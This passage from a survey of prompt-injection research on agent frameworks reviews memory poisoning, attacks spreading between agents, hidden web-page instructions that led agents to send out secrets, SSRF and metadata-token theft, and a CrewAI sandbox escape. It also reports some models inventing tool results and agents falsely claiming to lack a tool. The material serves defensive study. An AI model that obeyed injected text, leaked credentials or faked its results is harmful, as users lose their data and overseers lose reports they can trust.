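Wang and colleagues also moved hostile texts from a benchmark for tool results into tool descriptions, where almost none of them worked. With reasoning on, the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B fell from 41.8% to 0.1%. The likely reason is that a tool result is the newest text in the input, so the model notices a bare command there, while a tool description is one of many and has to specify when the model should act on it. A workflow that resists hostile web pages may therefore still be vulnerable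 to hostile tool descriptions. *SPA* (2026), a proposal for a secure agent design, treats tool descriptions as a separate attack surface for this reason.

### Memory and saved conversations

An injection normally ends with the session if the agent stores nothing, but with long-term memory, one successful injection can affect later sessions until someone deletes the stored record. Depending on what the agent saves, an ordinary user of a shared agent may be able to write to its memory, as may an outsider whose web page or email the agent reads.

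#### Attacks by ordinary users

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that a user could corrupt an agent's memory without any special access. Their attack, MINJA, exploits agents that save past requests with the reasoning that answered them, and retrieve similar cases as examples for new requests.

One target was an agent that looks up medical records. The attacker asks routine questions about a patient but adds a false claim that this patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent accepts the claim, reasons from it, and saves the exchange to memory. The attacker then repeats the questions with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, and the saved exchanges lead the agent to fill in what is missing. Eventually the memory contains normal-looking questions paired with corrupted reasoning. When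 a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these exchanges as examples and looks up the wrong patient.

Across medical, shopping and question-answering agents, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the corrupted reasoning, as did 76.8% of victims' later questions. The agents ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

The attack also requires that all users share one memory, which Dong and colleagues argue is common, and that the attacker know what the victim will ask about. The main experiments favoured the attack because the memory contained few honest records on the victim's subject. On one medical dataset, raising the number of unrelated honest queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 68.9% to 31.1%, but the rate stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and in the shopping agent.

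Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a much larger effect. They put six legitimate records in a medical agent's memory before the attack, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B. However, their attacker made only two hostile queries, compared with 15 in the original medical experiments, and they tested only one pair of patients. Their agent also compared requests by spelling instead of meaning. The experiment shows that a weak attack can fail against a memory with legitimate records, but a persistent attacker might still succeed.

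#### Attacks through content the agent reads

An outsider can get text into the agent's memory if the agent saves something from a document the outsider wrote. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) tested this over four sessions. A document in the first session presented a hostile rule as company policy, and the description of the agent's memory tool told it to save organisational rules. The agent saved the rule during that session in 2,517 of 2,520 runs. The rule was still available after two harmless sessions, when a request in the fourth triggered it. None of the defences tested stopped the agent from saving the rule, but the agent did not always act on it.

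Newer assistants also did not always act on the planted memories they saved. According to *Hidden in Memory* (2026), attacks planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases with both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The effect then depended on whether the user's later request was related to the memory. Attacks meant to cause an action succeeded from start to finish in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, when the request was related, and in at most 5% when it was not. A false memory about delivery addresses might therefore do nothing for weeks, until a customer asked about a delivery.

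*MemoryDojo* (2026) found that the memory system Mem0 stored hostile text in 60.75% of attempts, a lower rate than other memory systems. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts from a session, which may drop some of the attacker's wording. However, several hostile memories together could make an instruction look like an established requirement.

Some earlier demonstrations relied on unrealistic amounts of repetition. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one in which the agent had to store the same hostile text hundreds of times, which a simple check for duplicates would prevent. Newer attacks need far less repetition. *InjecMEM* (2026) needed only one interaction and no access to the memory store, and its text was retrieved in up to 35.4% of cases on MemoryOS. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) studied personal agents that absorb outside content into memory without the user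 noticing. Warnings in the prompt, memory filters and content tags each reduced the attacks but did not eliminate them.

#### Saved state

A stored instruction remains after the current conversation is cleared. In *From Storage to Steering* (2026), a user told a LangChain-style agent to remember a preference for a risky email tool. The researchers then restarted the agent to clear its short-term context and gave it several unrelated tasks. The stored preference still determined which tool the agent used for email.

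LangGraph's checkpoints also preserve hostile text. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), LangGraph saves a checkpoint after every node. If the support agent pauses for a manager's approval, the stranger's email is still in the message list when the run resumes, even days later. Unlike a memory attack, this doesn't depend on a search retrieving the text, because LangGraph restores the whole list.

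### Messages between agents

When agents work together, an attacker needs to reach only one of them, because the others read what it writes. The hostile instructions may last for one hand-over if the agents pass on short reports, or for the whole run if they share a message history.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) describes an early, now historical, demonstration with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It simulated a chain of agents in which one read emails, PDFs or web pages and others summarised, edited or wrote. The hostile text included an instruction to repeat the text in the agent's output, so each agent that obeyed passed it on, like a computer virus. To steal data, the attack had to compromise one agent that read outside documents, another that read the database, and a third that could write code to send the data away.

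Lee and Tiwari compared agents that all saw the complete message history with agents that saw only part of it. Self-copying attacks were about 20% less successful with partial histories, because one agent that failed to pass the text on could stop it from spreading. Without the copying instruction, the text rarely got past two agents when histories were partial, but it still reached every agent when the history was shared. Text also reaches every agent in a LangGraph workflow whose agents use one message list.

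SPLX's *The AI Agents That Trust Too Much* (2025) reports a test on LangManus, an open-source research system built on LangGraph. SPLX made up a technical protocol and published a web page about it, which included instructions that browsers do not display. A user then asked LangManus what the protocol was.

1. A planning agent assigned the research, and a supervisor passed it to the researcher agent.
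2. The researcher found the page and copied its text, including the hidden part, into its output.
3. The hidden text imitated the system's internal messages and demanded an urgent audit. The supervisor changed the plan and called the coder agent.
4. The coder read files that held secrets and sent their contents to an outside address.
5. The user received an ordinary summary of the protocol.

The researcher agent had no tool for running code, so it could not have done this alone. Dividing the work between agents did not separate the untrusted content from the secrets, because the agents acted on each other's text.

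SPLX sells security testing for AI systems, and its report doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts. The protocol was also made up, so its page could easily reach the top of the search results. A real attacker would have to compete with existing pages or wait for someone to search for something obscure.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists 14 ways to attack a multi-agent system and tests them all on a system of six agents. The attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a planted message spread through four-agent teams in both LangGraph and CrewAI every time. But the researchers put the message directly into an agent's system-level instructions, so the result shows how messages spread within a team, not how easily an outsider could plant one. The comparative tests of applications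 built with the frameworks are better evidence on that point.

Agents can also infect each other without exchanging messages. Fu and colleagues showed that a compromised coding agent could write hostile text into a project file, where it influenced a newly started agent that had no contact with the original attacker.

### How hand-overs hide the source

When an agent or a framework copies text into a new message, the text takes the new message's label. Unless the developer records sources separately, nothing shows that the copied text came from outside.

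Suppose the shop has one agent that summarises emails and another that replies. The summariser reads the hostile email and reports that the customer has a late parcel and would also like the details of a second order. The summary is accurate, and the summariser has not obeyed any hostile instruction. But the replying agent may act on the request and look up the second order. The summary doesn't contain the attacker's wording, so a filter that searches it for suspicious phrases would probably find nothing.

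A manager agent can give outside text still more authority. *From Spark to Fire* describes how a CrewAI manager collects its workers' outputs before it writes the next directive. A web page that influenced a worker's output can therefore influence that directive.

Memory can give injected text even more authority. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compares two agents, HERMES and OpenClaw. HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a sentence that arrived in a tool result can later reappear in the system prompt. HERMES was more vulnerable than OpenClaw to every class of attack in the study. Its looser rules about what to save also contributed to the difference.

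Lee and Tiwari tried to restore some of the missing information by tagging each agent's reply as written by an agent. This wasn't enough on its own, but it helped when combined with other defences. The tag identifies only the latest writer, so a summary of a stranger's email would have the same tag as a summary of the shop's returns policy.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead records where each value in a tool call came from. It traces the value back through earlier calls and counts the consecutive untrusted retrievals that contributed to it. It classes two or more as a "laundered" injection, and it treats a value with an unknown source as hostile. This record can matter even when the text contains no instruction. *SPA* notes that an agent may follow exactly the steps its user intended and still send a payment to a bank account number that an attacker supplied.

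## Controlled tests of applications built with the frameworks

To find out whether a framework makes an agent easier to hijack, researchers have to build the same application in more than one framework and attack each version in the same way. A demonstration on a single workflow can't separate the framework's effect from those of the model, the prompts and the tools. The main comparisons are between CrewAI and AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source framework for teams of agents. They used models that have since been replaced, so their attack success rates are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between frameworks is still informative.

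### An investment assistant built twice

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant in both CrewAI and AutoGen, using the same instructions, models and tools. An orchestration agent talked to the customer and passed work to a news agent and a stock agent. The news agent could search the web and read pages. The stock agent could use a database of customers' holdings, look up share prices and run Python code.

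Unit 42 attacked the applications in nine ways. Three of the attacks revealed which agents the application had, what their instructions were, and what inputs their tools accepted. The attacker could talk only to the orchestration agent, but that agent usually forwarded requests to whichever agent the attacker named.

Another three attacks used the assistant's tools to attack the systems around it. In the first, a server-side request forgery, the web reader fetched a page from a private server that the attacker could not reach directly. In the second, the code interpreter searched a shared folder for credentials. In the third, it obtained an access token from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives a virtual machine information about itself.

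Two attacks reached other customers' records. In one, the agent passed an SQL injection to a database tool that did not guard against it. In the other, the attacker asked for another customer's transaction by its number, and the tool returned it without checking whose it was. Unit 42 points out that such a request is hard to detect because nothing in it looks malicious.

Only the ninth attack was an indirect injection. A web page contained instructions to open a second address and include a summary of the conversation in that address. When the assistant opened the address, the attacker's server received the summary.

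Unit 42 concluded that most of the weaknesses were "largely framework-agnostic" and came from insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools. The transaction attack, for example, worked because the tool lacked a check, and both versions used the same tool. The support agent would have the same flaw if its order lookup returned any order whose number the model supplied. The shop would have to fix the lookup, since moving the agent to another framework would not help.

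Unit 42's tests show that the attacks can work in both CrewAI and AutoGen, but it gives no success rates, so one framework might still resist them more often than the other. Unit 42 also adapted some of the attack texts to each framework, because CrewAI's orchestrator delegates tasks, while AutoGen's uses special tools to transfer the conversation to another agent.

### A university assistant with five models

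Nguyen and Husain (2025), in *Penetration Testing of Agentic AI*, extended Unit 42's design and counted the outcomes. They built a student information system whose seven agents handled tasks such as academic advice, fees and course registration. The student records were synthetic. They ran each version of the system with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Grok 2 and Nova Pro.

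Nguyen and Husain used 13 scenarios, most of them very similar to Unit 42's. They report one outcome for each combination of scenario, model and framework, for a total of 130 cases. The AutoGen version refused 34 of its 65 attacks (52.3%), and the CrewAI version refused 20 of 65 (30.8%).

| Model | Refusals on AutoGen, out of 13 | Refusals on CrewAI, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
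| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Nova Pro | 8 | 4 |
| Total, out of 65 | 34 | 20 |

If the frameworks were equally resistant and all 130 cases were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1.3% of the time. But the cases are not independent, because the same 13 scenarios and five models recur. A model that lists its tools in one scenario will probably do so in others.

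A better comparison pairs each AutoGen case with the CrewAI case that had the same model and scenario. The outcomes were the same in 51 of the 65 pairs. In the other 14, the CrewAI version complied and the AutoGen version refused. Random variation between runs is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because it would normally produce some differences in both directions.

How far the result extends to other models is less clear. Grok 2 and Nova Pro account for 10 of the 14 differences. Without Grok 2, the gap shrinks from about 22 percentage points to 15. If each model counts as one observation, all five show a difference in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in 16. Five models can't give stronger evidence than that, however many scenarios each is tested on.

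The same data are too limited to rank the models. Nova Pro refused 12 of 26 attacks across both frameworks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2 each refused 10. Grok 2 tied for the most refusals on AutoGen but had the fewest on CrewAI.

#### Differences in the prompts

The larger problem is that the two versions mostly received different prompts. Nguyen and Husain describe the prompts as identical across frameworks, but the wording in their appendix matches in only two scenarios.

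Some of the changes could easily have affected the outcome. In three scenarios, the AutoGen prompts asked for the rules, guidelines and policies specified in an agent's system instructions. The CrewAI prompts asked about the agent's role, responsibilities, goal and current task, without mentioning system instructions. A model that had learned to protect its system prompt would be more likely to refuse the AutoGen wording. These scenarios account for four of the 14 differences.

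Another scenario used different tests for CrewAI and AutoGen. The CrewAI prompt asked the orchestrator to list its own tools, while the AutoGen prompt told the orchestrator to pass the request to the academic advising agent.

In the two identically worded scenarios (a request to read a page on an internal server and a request for a student's details), the AutoGen version refused five of 10 cases and the CrewAI version refused three. This gap is similar in size, but it comes from two cases, both with Nova Pro.

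#### What counted as a success

Most of the scenarios test direct requests from the user rather than hostile text in emails or web pages. In seven, the user asks the assistant to describe its agents, instructions or tools. In others, the user asks it to fetch a forbidden address, search files for secrets or pass a hostile string to a database tool.

One scenario is a baseline test in which the user asks for the details of a student with a given number. Nguyen and Husain describe the record as legitimate data and the test as a check on access controls, but they count compliance as a successful attack. Whether the agent should have refused depends on who was asking. Excluding this scenario barely changes the gap between the frameworks, with refusal rates of 51.7% on AutoGen and 30.0% on CrewAI.

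Only the thirteenth scenario hides instructions in other content. Text hidden in a news article tells the agent to send an outline of its conversation to an outside address. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash complied on AutoGen, while both it and GPT-4o complied on CrewAI. Nguyen and Husain don't state whether an agent fetched the article or the tester pasted it into the request. This scenario is the most relevant in the study to the support agent, but GPT-4o's result is the only evidence that CrewAI does worse on it.

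Nguyen and Husain counted an attack as a success if the agent tried to carry out the instruction, even if something outside the model then stopped it and no harm resulted. For example, Grok 2, running on CrewAI, wrote and executed code to request a token from Google's metadata service, but the request failed because the test machine was not on Google Cloud. Counting this as a success is reasonable, since the same agent could have obtained a real token on a Google Cloud machine.

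The SQL injection scenario is less clear because the study's database tools used parameterised queries, so an agent that complied and passed on the hostile string probably did no harm.

Some models also invented their results. When asked to read the page on the internal server, Grok 2 on CrewAI made up a web page. When asked to search files for secrets, it returned an encoded version of "Hello world!" as if it had found it. Nguyen and Husain call this "hallucinated compliance" and note that it is hard to classify, but they count both cases as successful attacks in their table. Counting them as refusals would raise CrewAI's total only from 20 to 22, so they do not explain the gap. But they show that CrewAI's attack success rate is not simply 100% minus its refusal rate.

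The count of refusals is just as broad, since it includes explicit refusals, false claims that the agent lacked a tool, and cases in which agents passed the task back and forth without making progress. Agents stuck in such a loop have not recognised an attack, and they might do the same with legitimate requests.

### Possible causes of the gap

Nguyen and Husain attribute AutoGen's higher refusal rate to how its agents hand over work. Their AutoGen version used the Swarm configuration, in which one agent transfers the conversation to another by calling a tool. They argue that each transfer gives the model a chance to reconsider the request. The receiving agent also gets the full conversation, so it may recognise an attack that a summary would have hidden.

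The CrewAI version was hierarchical, so a specialist agent might receive only the orchestrator's harmless-looking paraphrase of a hostile request. The orchestrator was also a single point of failure, since anyone who influenced it could influence every task it assigned.

These explanations are plausible, but Nguyen and Husain did not test them separately, for example by giving CrewAI's specialists the full conversation. They also can't account for four of the 14 differences, which came from three scenarios where the CrewAI prompt told the orchestrator not to delegate. In those scenarios, no paraphrase could have hidden anything from a specialist. A shared history has its own risk, because it helps hostile text reach every agent, as Lee and Tiwari found.

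#### A second comparison with the opposite result

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of organising agents within each framework. The researchers built teams of four agents for education, finance, healthcare, law and news, and wrote 300 attacks and 100 harmless tasks for them.

The testers ran 50 attacks of each of six types. Two types were direct: the user's request either contained a hostile instruction or falsely claimed that someone in authority had approved it. One was indirect, with the instruction placed in a tool's output. For the other three, the testers rewrote the system prompts of one or more agents to make those agents hostile. In half of the attacks, therefore, the attacker already controls part of the team, unlike a stranger sending an email.

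Kavathekar and colleagues tested three AutoGen configurations and two CrewAI configurations. In AutoGen's Magentic-One, a lead agent plans and assigns the work. In Round Robin, agents take turns in a fixed order, and in Swarm, each agent chooses the next. The CrewAI configurations were centralised and sequential. The researchers ran ten models on AutoGen but only seven of them on CrewAI, because of compatibility problems and cost.

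The safety score in the table below is highest when agents refuse an attack outright, lower when the attack fails without a refusal, and lowest when they carry it out. Utility is the share of the tools needed for harmless tasks that the agents called correctly. All figures are averages over models that ran on both frameworks.

| Configuration | Safety score, seven models | Safety score without Llama 3.1 8B | Utility, seven models |
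|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 31.1 | 30.9 | 46.2% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 20.2 | 21.3 | 54.6% |
| AutoGen, Swarm | 25.9 | 27.7 | 35.4% |
| CrewAI, centralised | 37.1 | 30.5 | 62.3% |
| CrewAI, sequential | 36.0 | 26.7 | 74.7% |

Kavathekar and colleagues concluded that CrewAI was safer than AutoGen, the opposite of Nguyen and Husain's result. Much of CrewAI's lead comes from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more often on CrewAI than on AutoGen. When that model is excluded, centralised CrewAI and Magentic-One are nearly equal, although sequential CrewAI stays ahead of Round Robin.

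The comparison closest to Nguyen and Husain's is Swarm against centralised CrewAI. CrewAI scored higher, with or without Llama 3.1 8B, and also did much better on harmless tasks. Swarm agents called only about a third of the tools those tasks required, which suggests that some of the AutoGen refusals in the university study were failures to get anything done. However, Nguyen and Husain report that their simple control questions, such as a request for the student's average grade, all worked.

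Within AutoGen, indirect injections succeeded in 27.4% of cases with Magentic-One, 51.8% with Swarm and 56.4% with Round Robin, averaged over all ten models. The framework, models and attacks were the same, so how the developer organised the agents changed the success rate by up to 29 percentage points. That is more than the gap between CrewAI and AutoGen in Nguyen and Husain's study, although the two figures measure different things.

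Magentic-One's low rate does not mean a lead agent is always safer, since direct injections succeeded against the system in more than 80% of cases on average. A lead agent may filter what a tool returns, but it acts on the user's request, which was hostile in these attacks.

#### Attacks on the orchestrator

In SPLX's test on LangManus, content from a web page reached a coding agent through the supervisor. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) demonstrates a similar attack on a system built with Google's Agent Development Kit. In this system, which recreates a target from a paper by Triedman and colleagues, an orchestration agent gives tasks to one agent that browses the web and another that runs code.

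Such an attack can succeed even if each agent resists injected instructions and refuses harmful requests when tested alone. Testing the support agent's model on hostile emails would therefore not be enough if the shop later put the agent in a team with other agents.

### Does the choice of framework matter?

The gap Nguyen and Husain found between AutoGen and CrewAI doesn't contradict Unit 42's findings, because the two studies measured different things. Unit 42 tested whether the same kinds of attack could work in both frameworks. On that point, Nguyen and Husain's results support Unit 42's, since each of their 13 scenarios succeeded with at least one model on each framework.

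Nguyen and Husain's data do not establish their stronger conclusion that AutoGen provides better baseline security than CrewAI. They compared one configuration of each framework, using prompts that mostly differed between the two, and Kavathekar and colleagues found the opposite with another set of attacks. The safest reading is that Nguyen and Husain's two applications behaved differently, for reasons that their study can't separate.

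The choice of framework may well still affect how often attacks succeed, because each framework makes some ways of organising agents easier than others and sets how much of the conversation each agent receives by default. But developers can often build the arrangement they want without changing frameworks, and the tools' permissions will still limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

### Evidence on LangGraph and n8n

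A smaller comparison included LangGraph and was more similar to the running example. In *The Insecure Agent Workflow Layer* (March 2026), joe-b-security gave a coding agent running GPT-5.4 a specification for customer operations software, and the agent built one version in CrewAI and another in LangGraph. Both versions could sort support tickets, write to customers, announce service incidents and grant access to systems. The post describes individual runs and gives no success rates.

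The specification required review before public announcements and an approval path for access grants. Both versions created approval records but did not wait for an answer. In one LangGraph run, the agent requested approval for a public message and posted it four seconds later, while the request was still pending. The CrewAI version granted a user access while the approval was pending. LangGraph can pause a run until a person approves it, but the generated code did not make the action depend on the approval.

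Both versions also gave the model more data than it needed, always requesting the full record even though the company's software offered a redacted view. One customer's account notes contained a dummy secret key. The CrewAI version copied the key into an internal channel, while the LangGraph version left it out of an email to the customer. The tasks differed, so the outcomes do not show that LangGraph is safer. In both cases, the model alone decided whether to reveal the key.

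joe-b-security then tested whether a planted document could make the LangGraph version publish an internal update. At first it could not, because the generated code chose the destination from keywords in the operator's request and never consulted the document. joe-b-security replaced this function with one in which a model chose the destination after reading the retrieved material. A blunt command in the document had no effect, and neither did a false report of a large data breach. But a document that resembled a routine company notice about where to post updates changed the destination from an internal channel to the public status page.

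The framework was the same before and after that change. The developer made the attack possible by letting retrieved text influence a decision that ordinary code had made. This is only one system, but it supports Unit 42's emphasis on design more directly than a comparison of refusal rates could.

veganmosfet's n8n workflow with the mock pump had no counterpart in CrewAI or LangGraph, so the result can't show whether another framework would have been safer. A matched test would also have to define what counts as the same application, since typical n8n and LangGraph workflows may place the same email in different message roles. If testers kept those roles, they would be comparing message roles as well as frameworks, but using the same role in both would remove a difference that developers encounter in practice.

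## What scans, advisories and incidents show about deployed workflows

An application that researchers build to attack may be weaker or stronger than the ones people use. In 2026, three groups instead examined workflows that developers had published, taken from n8n's template gallery and from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects.

Agents that run on GitHub Actions, which is not an agent framework, are in much the same position as the shop's support agent. A job can start when someone opens an issue (a bug report or request), which almost anyone can do on a public project. Many projects have an agent read the issue and label it, answer it or change the code. The agent reads strangers' text while it has access to the project's credentials.

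### Hijacking published workflows

*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces JAW, a tool that searches for workflows an outsider could hijack and then tries to hijack them. The researchers collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub repositories and all 9,154 public templates from n8n's gallery. JAW hijacked 4,174 of the GitHub workflows and eight of the n8n templates.

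JAW first runs three analyses, each of which answers a different question.

1. **Can an outsider trigger the agent?** JAW draws the workflow as a graph and attaches a condition to each connection, for example that a comment must begin with a certain word. A constraint solver, which looks for values that satisfy many conditions at once, then constructs an event that gets all the way to the agent.
2. **Where does the outsider's text land?** JAW puts a marker in each field the outsider controls, runs the workflow and follows the markers to the request the model receives. This taint tracking shows the text's message role, any warnings around it, and whether the workflow shortened or altered it on the way.
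3. **What can the agent do?** JAW intercepts the model's replies and substitutes tool calls of its own. The workflow's code then allows or blocks them, which reveals the real limits on the tools whether or not the model would have made those calls.

JAW then has a model write a hostile text, tries it, and revises it after each failure. An attack counts as successful only if it has a concrete result, such as a secret appearing where the attacker could read it. Fendley and colleagues ran private copies of the workflows with made-up credentials, so they put no real project at risk.

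One target was run-gemini-cli, a Google component that lets projects call the Gemini agent through a comment. The workflow placed the comment under a heading for user input, with a warning that the text was untrusted. It also limited the agent to a short list of commands. JAW generated a comment that resembled a bug report and asked for routine diagnostics. Using only permitted commands, the agent found credentials held by another process on the same machine and posted them in a comment on the issue. Google has since fixed the flaw.

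The paper describes nine of the GitHub cases, and all nine ended with leaked credentials. Six of the workflows had safeguards in the prompt, and three of those also restricted the agent in code. Most of the models were from 2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Codex 5.3 were from 2026.

Fendley and colleagues also removed parts of JAW to find out what an attacker needs to know. They tested each version on nine combinations of workflow and model, with three trials per combination. The complete tool succeeded in all nine, after an average of 2.3 to 6.0 attempts. Without information about how to trigger the agent, JAW failed in eight, and without the profile of the agent's tools, it failed in four. When it had the trigger but not the position of the attacker's text in the prompt, it failed in only one, though it needed more attempts than the complete tool in the other eight. The sample is small,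 but the results suggest that keeping a prompt template secret is weak protection.

The 4,174 findings involve 15 widely used components, and many projects have the same weakness because they use the same component. Fixing one component could therefore protect many projects, provided they install the update.

#### The n8n cases

The paper names two of the eight n8n templates. Chat-with-DB lets an agent query a PostgreSQL database, and a chat message led to an SQL injection. Cybersecurity-Bot lets an agent run shell commands, and a Telegram message led to command execution on the machine. Both templates used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, and neither had safeguards in the prompt or in code.

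Both attacks were direct injections, since the attacker was the person chatting with the agent. In each template, anyone who could send a message could use a very powerful tool unless the model refused. A newer model might refuse more of these requests, but with any model, the support agent would be safer with a tool that looks up one order than with one that runs any query the model writes.

### When a script trusts the agent's answer

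*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes TaintAWI, a program that looks for a related weakness by tracing outside text through a workflow's files, without running the workflow. The researchers applied it to 13,392 GitHub workflows that use AI components. It flagged 519, and manual review confirmed 496 of them as exploitable. This is weaker evidence than JAW's because the reviewers judged that attacks would work without carrying them out.

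TaintAWI searches for two patterns. In the first, outside text reaches the prompt of an agent that has tools. In the second, outside text influences a model's answer that a later script acts on. TaintAWI found 419 cases of the second pattern and 103 of the first. These counts include 26 workflows that had both.

A workflow in OpenAI's repository for its Codex coding agent had both patterns. It gave an agent the title and text of each new issue and asked for suitable labels. A script then applied the labels the agent returned. Anyone could trigger the workflow. Even if the agent had no tools, an attacker who changed its answer could change what the script did. n8n workflows have the same weakness when a later node acts on an agent's answer without checking it.

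The confirmed cases vary widely in severity. In 391, an attacker could change something on GitHub, but this includes adding a wrong label or posting an unwanted comment. In 307, the attacker could influence a shell command or another tool. Only four involved sending data out over the network. A mislabelled issue and a credential leak each count as one case, although the leak is much more serious.

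#### Missing guards

TaintAWI found a path from outside text to an agent or script in 881 workflows before it checked who could start each one. Effective guards protected 362 of these, for example by running the agent only for people with permission to change the project. Of those 362, 335 had a guard built into the AI component, and only 56 had a check that the workflow's developer added (29 had both). Yet only 21 of the 1,033 AI components that Wang, Hou and colleagues examined offered any control over who could start them.

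They did not count warnings in the prompt as guards. An instruction to ignore injection attempts is part of the prompt the attacker is trying to override, while a permission check runs in code and gives the same result however persuasive the issue's text is.

Of the 496 confirmed cases, 153 were already public but still unfixed, and 343 were new. Wang, Hou and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases for disclosure, those whose repository had at least one GitHub star or whose workflow had run successfully at least once. The other 156 had neither, so some may be abandoned experiments. Among the 187 prioritized cases, 102 had no private channel for reporting a flaw, which makes these problems harder to fix even after someone finds them.

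#### Comparing the two GitHub scans

The JAW and TaintAWI scans each found problems in about 3.7% of the GitHub workflows they examined, but the match is a coincidence. JAW's 112,568 workflows include ordinary ones that use no language model, while all of TaintAWI's use an AI component. JAW found more than eight times as many workflows with problems.

JAW's broader definition of an attacker probably explains part of the difference. TaintAWI treats a workflow as sufficiently guarded if only project members can start the agent. JAW also covers attacks in which an outsider hides instructions where a member is unlikely to notice them, or edits an issue after a member has read it but before the agent does. A member then starts the agent in good faith. JAW's search also includes agents that developers call from their own code, which TaintAWI's collection could miss.

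### Why so few n8n templates were hijacked

The n8n result looks more reassuring than the findings of *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026), which analysed 6,003 public n8n templates that use a language model. In 68.32% of them, the model's output could reach an external action, such as sending a message or writing to a database, with no sign of human approval. Only 2.78% had an explicit human approval step before an external action.

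The studies counted different things, as the following table shows.

| Study | Workflows examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fendley and colleagues, GitHub | 112,568, with or without a model | An attack that worked on a copy | 4,174 (3.7%) |
| Fendley and colleagues, n8n | 9,154, with or without a model | An attack that worked on a copy | 8 (0.09%) |
| Wang and colleagues, GitHub | 13,392, all with an AI component | An attack path that a reviewer judged exploitable | 496 (3.7%) |
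| Tang and colleagues, n8n | 6,003, all with a model | A path from the model's output to an external action, without human approval | 4,101 (68.3%) |

Tang and colleagues checked whether any path of up to six steps led from each model node to an external action, but not who could supply the model's input. A template that summarises its owner's spreadsheet every Monday and posts the summary to Slack would count, although no outsider can write to the spreadsheet. In its first step, JAW would normally discard that template, because it searches for a route that starts from an event an outsider can cause.

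What the action does also matters. If an n8n workflow always sends the model's answer back to the customer who wrote in, and the model has no access to orders, a hostile email could make the answer rude or wrong, but only the attacker would receive it. Tang and colleagues would still count this as a path to an external action. Fendley and colleagues count an attack only if it steals credentials, reads or changes protected data, or sends a request to a connected service on the attacker's behalf. An attack on the shop's actual support agent could meet that test because the agent can look up other customers' orders.

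JAW also needs to run the workflow and produce an attack that works. If a path depends on code that JAW cannot analyse, JAW classes it as unknown, even though an attacker might be able to use it. JAW may also miss workflows that run on a timer and then fetch hostile text, because its search starts from events that outsiders can cause. The support agent would be such a workflow if it checked the mailbox every 15 minutes through a Gmail tool. Eight is therefore a minimum for the number of templates that can be hijacked. Fendley and colleagues do not report how many templates dropped out at each stage, so the share that is safe is unknown.

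#### Approval and checks in the templates

The 68.32% figure is also uncertain. It consists of 26.52% in which the model's output could reach an action directly and 41.80% in which it first passed through a step such as a condition or a parser. These intermediate steps often exist to catch badly formed output. In one template, Claude extracts the amounts and the vendor's name from a scanned invoice, and code then repairs the format and searches for duplicates. Tang and colleagues point out that such checks do not establish that the extracted values match the invoice. If hostile text on an invoice made the model report a false amount in the correct format, that amount could pass the checks.

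The analysis also follows connections between ordinary workflow steps and treats the links between an agent and its tools separately. It could therefore miss an action that an agent takes through an attached tool, which is how the support agent would send mail. It could also count a workflow that only saves a draft as having an external action, even though a person still has to press send.

The 2.78% figure for human approval is also approximate. Tang and colleagues required strong evidence, such as a dedicated approval node, so they may have missed informal reviews. But they counted a template as having human approval if any path included an approval step, even if the model could act through another path without one.

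Templates are also not production systems. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, and whoever installs one has to add credentials and may change the model, the tools or the approval steps. A flawed template puts people at risk only if someone installs it, but a popular one could spread the same mistake to many businesses. Tang and colleagues warn that their sample may not represent companies' private workflows. The GitHub scans are closer to practice because the files came from the projects themselves, but a file's presence does not prove that the workflow runs or that its credentials still work.

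### CrewAI's code interpreter

CrewAI used to include a Code Interpreter Tool, which ran Python code that an agent wrote. The CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), first published on 30 March as VU#221883, describes how an attacker could use prompt injection to exploit that tool and attack the machine it ran on. Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported the flaws.

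CrewAI's code-execution tool was supposed to run code in a Docker container, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. If Docker was unavailable, CrewAI switched to a weaker Python sandbox without stopping the agent. The sandbox blocked some dangerous modules but not one that could call C functions, so code could escape. An attack could work only if the developer had given the agent the tool or turned on code execution, and the tool was running in the weaker sandbox. The attacker also had to get a hostile instruction to the agent and have the model write or pass on the code.

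The advisory lists four vulnerabilities. Two involve the switch to the weaker sandbox, which an attacker could exploit to run code. The third is in a JSON-loading tool that did not check file paths and could read other files on the server. The fourth is in the search tools, which did not check web addresses properly and could fetch pages from internal systems or a cloud provider's private services. An attacker who influenced the agent could combine these vulnerabilities to run code, read files and steal credentials.

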